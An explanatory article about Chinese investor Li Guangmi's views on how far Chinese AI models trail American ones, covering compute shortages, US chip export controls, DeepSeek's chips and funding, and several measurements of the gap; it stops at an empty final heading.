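# Li Guangmi on the US–China AI gap, computing power and chip export controls

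## Who Li Guangmi is and where his views are recorded

Li Guangmi (李广密) is the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing investment firm that buys stakes in technology companies and publishes research on them. He also comments regularly, mostly in Chinese, on the frontier laboratories, which are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. He often discusses how far Chinese laboratories trail American ones. People in the field usually express this gap as the number of months between an American model reaching some level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Alongside this gap, he discusses China's shortage of the specialised chips used to train models and the US export controls that restrict the sale of those chips.

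Li knows many of the people who build AI models, and his firm invests based on his judgement of them. He does not build models himself. On 26 January 2025, six days after the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, he held a closed-door meeting with dozens of AI researchers, investors and practitioners to work out how DeepSeek had built the model.

### Shixiang and its research

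In *DeepSeek*, an issue of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Shixiang as a venture capital firm spun out from Sequoia China, the former Chinese arm of the American investor Sequoia Capital. According to F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, a profile in an online investor database, Li joined Sequoia China's technology team after graduating in 2015 and founded Shixiang in late 2019. F4 Fund gives no source for those dates, so they are only probable.

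Shixiang buys into large private companies late in their growth, sometimes from earlier shareholders, whereas a typical venture firm backs founders at the start. Its clients are mainly Chinese entrepreneurs and internet companies that want to own technology assets abroad. According to F4 Fund, Shixiang has invested more than $1 billion in more than twenty companies. Such a firm has to compare American and Chinese labs as competing investments, which partly explains Li's interest in the gap between them.

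The firm publishes its research under the name Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), including nearly 200 long reports and a companion podcast. Li shares this work with Zhong Kaiqi, who leads Shixiang's AI research and co-writes its quarterly reports on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Overseas Unicorn's reports are therefore good evidence of the firm's views but weaker evidence of Li's own.

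### Stakes in the companies he judges

Shixiang has owned a small part of DeepSeek since mid-2026. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and paid for it out of the fund's profits. It took no outside money until 2026. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports, based on a listed company's regulatory filing, that this first round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, including the new money.

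Press reports and company registry data independently point to the same figure for Shixiang's investment in DeepSeek, about 1.5 billion yuan (roughly $220 million). The National Business Daily reporter 叶 (2026), in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, relayed press reports that Shixiang had put in that amount, compared with about 20 billion yuan from Liang and 10 billion from Tencent. 叶 asked five of the larger investors to confirm the round, and none replied. Company registry data followed a month later. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), Shixiang holds about 5% of a partnership that owns about 8.52% of DeepSeek. That gives Shixiang a stake of about 0.43%, which comes to 1.5 billion yuan out of 350 billion.

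The stake apparently gives no say in how Liang runs the company. 叶 cited reports that almost all the outside money went into a partnership managed by Liang. Its investors reportedly have no votes, but they get preferential access to financial information and priority in later funding rounds. Neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed those terms. If they are accurate, Li may now have information about DeepSeek's finances that he is not free to discuss.

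Shixiang also joined the next round. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) listed a Shixiang investment vehicle among the investors, without giving an amount, and put DeepSeek's new valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan. New shares would have diluted Shixiang's original holding to about 0.35%, worth about 2.2 billion yuan at that valuation. The first investment had therefore gained more than 40% on paper in about five months.

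F4 Fund names three other holdings: the games company Epic Games; ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops its own AI models; and SpaceX, which now has an AI division. It gives no sizes or dates for them. Li has discussed a model portfolio of AI companies that included Anthropic, but F4 Fund treats this as commentary and lists no Anthropic stake. No holding in OpenAI has been found either. This is weak evidence that no such holdings exist, since the profile names only four of more than twenty investments.

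How these interests might bias Li's views depends on the date. In January 2025 DeepSeek had no outside shareholders, so Shixiang stood to gain nothing directly from its reputation. But participants at Li's meeting also praised the research culture of ByteDance, and his firm may already have held ByteDance shares. DeepSeek opened talks with investors in April 2026, about two months before Shixiang bought in. Shixiang would have benefited from a low price when buying but a high one afterwards, so it is hard to guess which way any bias ran that spring. From the summer of 2026 Li speaks as a shareholder, so any bias would clearly be in DeepSeek's favour.

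### His own words, and other people's

Li explains his own views most fully on the podcast of the journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺商业访谈录), where he is the recurring guest in a series called "Global LLM Quarterly Report" (全球大模型季报). An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The fourth instalment dates from September 2024 and the ninth from April 2026, so they came about four months apart on average. Li returns to the same questions in these dated episodes, so listeners can see when he changes his mind.

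The episodes are conversations, so the figures Li gives in them are an informed investor's impressions, not measurements made with fixed tests and a stated method. Machine-generated summaries, such as those on Podwise, help in finding the right episode but can mix up what the host and guest said, so they can't be relied on for what Li said.

The notes of the January 2025 meeting on DeepSeek are much easier to misuse, because they can easily be mistaken for Li's own opinion. Shixiang hosted the meeting, and Schneider and colleagues, whose English translation appeared two days later, name Li as its organiser. The notes condense the remarks of dozens of people into a numbered list of points without identifying the speakers. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, a second English translation, includes a disclaimer that the discussion "does not represent the views or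 positions of any particular individual or institution."

The contents support the disclaimer. One point is that China might next pursue multimodality, the handling of images and sound as well as text. A later point is that multimodality is not very critical because intelligence comes mainly from language. Presumably two people disagreed and the note-taker kept both views. Another point begins, "When investing, we always choose the most advanced talent", which sounds like Li, but there were other investors in the room. The notes' estimate that China was three to nine months behind can't be attributed to Li in particular either, so his own estimates have to come from other sources.

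The English versions introduce further errors. Schneider and colleagues used machine translation for a long technical portion of about thirty points. Where the two translations overlap, they sometimes conflict, as in a remark comparing R1 with "Consensus 32", a method that puts the same question to a model thirty-two times and takes the most common answer. Schneider and colleagues describe the change from Consensus 32 to R1 as "moving from deep processing to parallelization", while Geopolitechs describes it as "replacing a parallel process with a serial one". Geopolitechs' version must be right, because thirty-two separate attempts can run in parallel, whereas R1 works through a problem in one long chain of reasoning.

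Some of the factual points are also hearsay, including a rumour that Liang labels training data himself. But the notes record how knowledgeable people in Chinese AI talked among themselves within a week of R1's release, before a standard account had formed.

Li moderated a panel of prominent Chinese AI researchers at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, and closed with an appeal of his own. The answers, including those about China's chances of overtaking the United States, belong to the panellists. Li's questions show what he thought worth asking, but they don't necessarily show what he believed, since a moderator may put a premise to a panel so that someone will challenge it.

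### Computing power and open models

Most of what Li discusses in these settings depends on compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Compute depends mainly on the number and quality of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia.

Training needs so much of it for a reason that simple arithmetic brings out. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), predicts the next, and adjusts its parameters according to the error. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text, the total *C* is therefore roughly

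*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

The formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations for training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A modern AI chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years to finish, while ten thousand of them working together without interruption would need a little over seventeen days. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow connections leave them idle, so the speed of the links between chips matters almost as much as the speed of the chips.

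Pretraining accounts for only part of the compute a model needs. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, and many of its attempts fail. Participants at Li's meeting said that R1 makes sixteen attempts at each problem, which are then checked to see which are right. Laboratories also run many experiments before they settle on a method, although a follower that already knows what works can skip many of them. Once the model is in use, each answer takes a little more compute.

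R1 is an open-weight model, meaning DeepSeek published its parameters and anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access. People in the industry, including the participants at Li's meeting, often call models like R1 "open source", though developers who release the parameters usually withhold the training data. A published model crosses borders easily, but serving it to millions of people still takes chips, and the US government restricts chip exports.

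### US chip controls since 2022

The controls began with a Commerce Department rule of 7 October 2022. It required a licence, which the department would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100 exceeded both. The rule also restricted the equipment and expertise that China would need to make comparable chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but much the same calculating speed, and Chinese companies could legally buy them for about a year. According to the January 2025 notes, DeepSeek had both older A100s, which exceeded the limits, and some H800s, which complied with them.

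On 17 October 2023 the department closed the loophole. It replaced the link-speed test with limits on calculating speed, both in total and relative to chip size, which barred the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but faster and larger memory, so it was poor for training but decent for running finished models. On 2 December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

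Policy then changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop chips reaching China through other countries. In April the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China by requiring a licence, and in May it withdrew the Biden rule before its main provisions took effect. It reversed course on the H20 in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% going to the United States. The Commerce Department put this into its rules in mid-January 2026, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

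The AGI-Next panel met in the weeks between the announcement and the rule. By then supply depended on both Washington and Chinese regulators, who had been pressing domestic companies to buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's permitted ones.

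## How far behind he has judged Chinese models to be

Li's only recorded judgement of the gap dates from 10 January 2026, when he called Chinese companies "followers" and gave no figure. No estimate in months for 2023, 2024 or 2025 has been found that is clearly his own, so there is too little evidence to show whether he thought the gap was shrinking or growing over those years. Other people have given figures, and several groups have tried to measure the gap, so his description can be compared with their estimates.

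### Li's own words, year by year

Nothing from Li survives from 2023. As an example of opinion at the time, Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023) quotes Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University, who put the best Chinese models level with GPT-3.5. That model was behind the original ChatGPT, which was then almost thirteen months old, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4.

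There is no figure for 2024 either, though Li may well have given one in the quarterly conversations he was by then recording with Zhang Xiaojun. The podcast database Pod Engine has transcripts of 101 of the show's 161 episodes, but only subscribers can read them in full. The only candidate for 2025 is the range of three to nine months in the notes of his January meeting, which represents the participants collectively, not Li alone.

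The 2026 remark comes from the AGI-Next panel, where Li asked what China would need to move "from being followers today to leaders in the future", according to the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He named no American model for comparison and mentioned no change from an earlier view. The phrase was only the premise of a moderator's question, but none of the panellists' published answers disputes it. It also fits his comment a little earlier that Chinese companies had been busy chasing general capabilities and so may have given exploration less priority. Once they had caught up, he expected Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team to have "Claude moments" during 2026, presumably meaning distinctive successes like Anthropic's in coding.

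A follower, in this sense, is a laboratory that reproduces a new method after another laboratory has shown that it works. A follower could be six weeks behind or more than a year, so Li's remark doesn't specify the size of the gap.

### What a gap in months measures

The gap in months at a given level of ability can't be measured until a Chinese model reaches that level. For the newest American model, its age so far is only a minimum for the gap. An average of completed catch-ups leaves out those still under way, so it will prove too short if the current American lead turns out to be long.

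The estimated gap between US and Chinese models depends heavily on which release dates are compared, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. R1 was DeepSeek's response to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *2025*, a review of the year in language models, the software developer Willison (2025) dates the start of this approach to o1's first release in September 2024. That was a preview, and the full model followed in December.

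| Counted from | Date | Time to R1 (20 January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 days, about 4.3 months |
| Full o1 | 5 December 2024 | 46 days, about 1.5 months |

Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. DeepSeek presented R1 as comparable to the full o1, so a month and a half is the time it took to match that level of performance. OpenAI's preview had already shown that the method worked, so 4.3 months is closer to the time it took to reproduce the method. DeepSeek also released its own preview, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024, so the gap between the two previews was only 69 days.

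Neither count includes the time a model spends inside a laboratory before release. OpenAI must have had a working o1 for some time before September 2024, and counting from that earlier date would lengthen the gap. DeepSeek also had R1 before publishing it, so the gap would change by the difference between the two delays. If OpenAI had held its model for six months and DeepSeek for one, the 4.3 months would become 9.3. Those holding times are invented, but real delays can also last months. OpenAI announced o1's stronger successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, before R1 appeared to draw level, and released it only on 16 April 2025.

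The choice of test matters just as much. In *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告*, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2025) gave more than thirty American and Chinese models reasoning problems in Chinese. On problems that combined text and images, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro ranked among the world's best. On olympiad problems, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, ahead of the Chinese models. The gap would look much smaller from the image problems alone.

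The size of the gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot published results for its new Kimi K3 on 35 tests it had chosen. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. From these results, a reader could conclude that China was ahead, level or behind.

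Some figures that look like current lags are forecasts of how long catching up will take. 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), which draws mainly on users' experience, concludes that Chinese models have basically caught up in everyday Chinese conversation, but expects them to need another one to two years for long, complicated programming work done by AI agents. That forecast would equal today's gap only if Chinese laboratories took exactly as long to make the remaining progress as American ones did.

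### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has compared the two countries most systematically. It combines results from many tests into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The underlying model of test scores is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* describes how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should get half marks. Estimating all these quantities together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes two points on it: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

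On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of between four and fourteen months. This supports Li's word "followers" in its plain sense, since no Chinese model had taken the overall lead by the time he used it. Epoch's average and the 4.3 months from o1-preview to R1 also both fall within the range of three to nine months given by participants at the January 2025 meeting.

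*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published on 8 May 2025 by the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, gave a lower estimate, with Chinese models "likely" three to six months behind. The report weighed funding, regulation, talent, the spread of the technology and computing power as well as model performance to reach its overall view of the competition, so its range is an analyst's judgement rather than the result of a fixed procedure. Epoch's scores make that range plausible for that spring. DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May, scored 141.8, almost the same as the 141.6 of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February. The gap was therefore at least about three months, and may have been longer if another American model reached that level sooner.

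By the end of the year the gap looked wider. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, a little below o3, which scored 146.8 and was by then eight months old. The margins of error overlap, so one of them may have matched o3. None was near Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 in November.

### Why a score difference is not a time lag

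Many published comparisons give a difference in scores and no dates. Converting one into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising at the time:

lag ≈ score difference ÷ points gained per month.

That pace has varied. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Epoch's scores rose by 4.2 points in fifteen months, or about 0.3 points a month. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, they rose by 20 points in less than fourteen months, or about 1.5 a month. A three-point deficit meant a lag of nearly eleven months at the first pace and two months at the second. The lag can therefore shrink even when the difference in scores stays the same or grows.

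The same calculation indicates how precise an estimate in months can be. Epoch's margin of error for the original R1 runs from 136.9 to 141.2, a range of 4.3 points, or almost three months at 1.5 points a month. This index therefore cannot settle arguments over whether China was three or five months behind in early 2025.

Another problem with scores on a single test is that they can't exceed 100%. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, reproduces figures from the 2025 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of AI. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On MMMU, where the questions include images, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1. Chinese models clearly improved a lot in 2024, but by the end of the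 year the best models were close to full marks on MMLU, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

The best-known figure of 2026, from Stanford's AI Index, has the same weakness. Stanford published the 2026 index on 13 April, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). Lee Shih Ta (2026) reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that the index put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at 2.7% as of March, with each country ahead in some rankings. The title of 申 and 董 (2026), *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, presents this as a sign that the two countries are now running side by side.

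The percentage alone can't support that. The 2025 edition of the index calculated a similar percentage from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. If the 2.7% also comes from these ratings, it corresponds to about 1,500 against 1,460, which means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the difference to 1.6% without changing any votes. Votes on short conversations are also weak evidence of performance on long programming tasks, where 虎嗅网 found the largest difference.

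Another measurement covering the same month was several times larger. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the gap on leading tests at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, which include March. Both figures may be right, because the two organisations compared different scores, but neither measures the gap in months.

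### Kai-Fu Lee and Tang Jie

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China and now heads the AI company 01.AI, has given the kind of dated estimate that is missing for Li. In June 2024, according to 格隆匯's *縮短至6個月!李開復談中美大模型差距*, he put the gap at six months. He based this on a public leaderboard where six American models ranked above the best Chinese one. All six had appeared within the past six months, so the Chinese model had beaten everything older. This is a reasonable way to get an upper limit on the lag for that leaderboard on that day. Lee had an interest in the answer, because the Chinese model was his own company's Yi-Large. He added that OpenAI's next model might stretch the gap to a year or more.

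In March 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Kai-Fu Lee (李开复) told Reuters that China was probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. The News International quotes him as saying that he had previously thought China was "six to nine" months behind, and behind in everything. By early 2026, he had told the *Financial Times* that the gap had shrunk to about three months when DeepSeek's model came out, but that Google's Gemini had since widened it to perhaps twelve. He expected it to keep varying, "perhaps with six months as a midpoint".

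Epoch's average of seven months is close to that midpoint, and its range of four to fourteen months supports the idea of a gap that widens and narrows with each big release. Twelve months looks high for the end of 2025, but this again depends on the starting date. The best Chinese models were then roughly level with OpenAI's o3, which puts the gap at eight months if counted from o3's release and a year if counted from its announcement.

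Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, was more pessimistic. In his talk at AGI-Next, shortly before Li's panel, he warned against reading too much into the success of Chinese open-weight models. ChinaTalk translates him as saying that the gap "might still be widening" because American models are mostly closed. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, the reason he gives is instead that the United States has many models it has not released.

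The second version is the better argument. Outsiders can test a closed model if its owner sells access to it, and Epoch's index includes many such models, but they can't test one that nobody outside the company may use. If American laboratories were holding back their best models for longer than before, the true gap could grow while every public measurement of it stayed the same. Tang offered no evidence of how long they were holding models back, so he was warning about what the measurements might miss. He had little to gain by saying this, since Zhipu publishes open-weight models itself.

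### The gap in late 2026

*美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), published on 6 December, gives the newest comparison and shows a large American lead on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47.

A difference of 18 points is about 28% of the leader's score, compared with the 6% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported in June. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised its index at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. Part of its fall may also come from American models released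 since the revision, such as Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

祁 thinks the revision was justified, because what matters now is whether a model can finish complex programming work, act on its own for long periods and solve hard scientific problems. These are largely the abilities in which 虎嗅网 had found Chinese models weakest in June, before the revision, so the new index probably reveals a difference that already existed. Converting the 18 points into months would require the date on which an American model first scored 47 on the same version of the index.

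## How scarce computing power and export controls affect the race

Li's clearest recorded comments on computing power come from the AGI-Next panel on 10 January 2026. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he asked Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, "Are you afraid of the widening compute gap?" The question implied that the gap was growing, and Lin did not dispute this. Li did not mention the US chip controls on the panel, and he does not argue for or against them in any text that is clearly his, although he may do so in his long podcast conversations.

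Li ended the panel by calling for young researchers to get more compute, more patience, and three to five years to work. He hoped China might then one day have its own Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and longtime former chief scientist of OpenAI. Washington influences how many chips Chinese companies can buy, but Li's appeal concerns how they use the chips they have. The companies decide how many go to people with untested ideas, and three of the four panellists worked at such companies.

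### Why a follower needs less compute

According to the notes of the January 2025 meeting, participants explained how a country short of chips could stay close behind. *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (Cosmia Nebula, 2025) contains the notes in Chinese and English.

Participants compared AI progress to a step function, a graph that stays flat and then jumps. To find the next jump, a leader has to train many models, most of which don't produce one. A follower can see the finished result and aim for it from the start. Participants estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the leader's compute, but they gave no calculation, so the figure is a rule of thumb. They also thought R1's efficiency would not affect long-run demand for compute, because every company was short of it.

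Participants thought that 10,000 chips might be no better than 1,000 for exploring a new direction, but that 100 would probably be too few because each attempt would take too long. For example, an experiment that needs 240,000 chip-hours would take a day on 10,000 chips, ten days on 1,000 and a hundred days on 100. A laboratory with 100 chips could therefore try only three or four ideas a year, and the leader might move on in the meantime.

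According to the participants, some efficiency methods that work on 2,000 chips fail on 10,000, where stability matters more. Larger clusters are interrupted more often. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 2,000 would stop about once a day.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, makes it even cheaper to follow the leading labs. But a model trained only to imitate another cannot detect the other model's errors. Participants said that distillation also makes a model's answers less varied, which limits how capable it can eventually become, and that nobody could overtake OpenAI this way. They also worried that a lab that used distillation to get past a hard problem would not understand that problem when the next generation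 of methods arrived.

These limits apply only to distillation. Developers can then train a distilled model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers even if the teacher model would not have found them. One participant expected models distilled from R1 to improve a lot at that stage. Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In other fields, a follower has no such reward to learn from and remains more dependent on its teacher.

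### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek was the participants' main example of a follower, so its chip count matters. From public information, they estimated that it had 10,000 older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s bought before the ban. They rejected a claim by Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, that it had 50,000 chips. Wang meant H100s, which are about three times as fast as A100s. The participants' estimate is equivalent in computing speed to about 6,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of Wang's figure.

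The A100s are well documented. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 of them in a data centre it built in 2021, before the controls. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers the purchase. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

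The formula for training compute given earlier provides a check on V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, which works out to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That speed is plausible for an H800, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 on the chips it named. The calculation doesn't show how many other chips the company owned.

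Later estimates of the total were higher. A few days after the meeting, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Because H20s are much slower, the whole collection has the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, so the estimate supports Wang less than the number of chips suggests. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, which it could not have bought legally. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

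The participants were therefore probably right that DeepSeek didn't have 50,000 H100s, but their own figure is better read as a minimum. Their statement that DeepSeek had bought no banned chips is still disputed.

### A worked example

The claim that following costs a tenth as much has very different consequences for different laboratories. If *f* is the follower's cost as a share of the leader's, and *r* is its research compute as a share of the leader's, then

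time to follow = (*f* ÷ *r*) × time the leader took.

The table shows this for a leader that took a year to reach a new step. The cases are illustrations, not estimates for real companies.

| Follower | *f* | *r* | Time to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's research compute | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 year |
| A hundredth of the leader's research compute | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 years |
| A tenth of total compute, mostly used to serve customers | 1/10 | 1/35 | 3.5 years |
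| A tenth of research compute, used a quarter as efficiently | 4/10 | 1/10 | 4 years |

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and needs only a tenth as much to repeat each step, it stays one step behind for as long as the leader keeps the same pace. With a hundredth of the compute, it falls further behind each year unless it skips steps or finds a route that needs less compute. Chinese models' average lag of seven months did not grow steadily between 2023 and 2025. This suggests that the best Chinese laboratories had closer to a tenth of the leader's compute than a hundredth, or that they needed less than a tenth as much to follow.

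The third case adds the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research in 2024 and $2 billion on running its models for users, so research took roughly 70%. Lin told the panel that meeting daily delivery needs used up most of his side's compute. If a Chinese laboratory had a tenth of the leader's total compute and could spare only 20% of it for research, its research compute would be one thirty-fifth of the leader's. Cui reports in *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环”* that Zhipu limited sales of its subscription for programmers in the month of the panel because a rush of new users had strained its computing resources.

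DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌 (Waves) that the best Chinese teams needed about twice the compute of the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. Needing four times the compute would cancel much of the compute that a follower saves. DeepSeek's later models must have closed part of that gap. Liang also said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

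The cost of failed experiments is harder to include in the total. The best-known figure for DeepSeek's costs is the $5.576 million it reported for V3, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, told Congress in April 2025 that this covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. Even as a follower, DeepSeek could not skip all of these experiments, because it had to test for itself the several design changes it made to save compute.

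Even if followers always need the same fraction of the leaders' chips, they will need more chips as the leaders' models grow. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and a single leading model could need millions by 2030. If a follower needs a tenth as many chips as the leader, its requirement rises from 2,500, close to the number DeepSeek used for V3, to 100,000 once the leader uses a million. That is far more than the participants thought DeepSeek had, and they said it might do better with 100,000 or 200,000.

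### What the panel expected

At AGI-Next, Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% and called that optimistic. He estimated that the US had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China, but said the more serious difference was how much of it American laboratories spent on the next generation of research. In the table, a laboratory can keep pace with a tenfold disadvantage in compute but drops out with a hundredfold one.

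Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently joined Tencent, thought it "highly likely" that a Chinese company would become the leader in AI. He expected Chinese teams to reproduce any proven method quickly and improve on parts of it, as Chinese manufacturers had done with electric cars. But he said leadership depended on solving the shortage of computing power and of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. He also wanted customers to be more willing to pay and more people to be ready to try unproven ideas. Earlier in the panel, when Li asked which company would probably lead any new approach by 2027, Yao had named OpenAI.

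The two forecasts are closer than they sound, because Lin gave a probability that took the obstacles into account, while Yao described what could happen if China overcame them. Neither said whether "leading" meant having the best model, the most users or the highest revenue, and a Chinese company could plausibly achieve one of these without the others.

Lin also saw some good in the shortage, because a poor laboratory has to make its algorithms and hardware work closely together, while a rich one can be wasteful. He missed a chance to do this in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked him what kind of model they should plan for, since a new chip takes about three years. He didn't dare to predict, and now regrets it, because the basic design of the models has hardly changed. Tang Jie of Zhipu went further and called brute-force scaling the "dumbest" way to raise the upper limit of intelligence.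 He proposed judging laboratories by how much intelligence they gain for each unit of resources, which would favour companies with fewer chips.

The panellists had a stake in how people heard their complaints. In Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026), one analyst suggests they were lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia chips. The timing fits, since Washington had just agreed to H200 sales but Chinese regulators were still discouraging purchases. Lin's estimate still deserves consideration, because outside comparisons also show a large gap.

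### How large the compute gap is

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If ten Chinese companies shared that total equally, each would have a tenth of OpenAI's compute, which is the smaller end of Lin's range. The real shares are unequal, so a large company such as ByteDance would have more than a tenth and a start-up much less.

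Chinese chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia is improving quickly too, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Chinese companies also use other domestic chips, stocks of older Nvidia chips and data centres abroad, so these comparisons of Huawei and Nvidia don't measure the gap between the two countries.

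High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Epoch doubts that China can make enough of it to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Investors are hopeful about Chinese memory in general. Shares in CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading, valuing the company at about 500 billion yuan, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

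### What the export controls achieve

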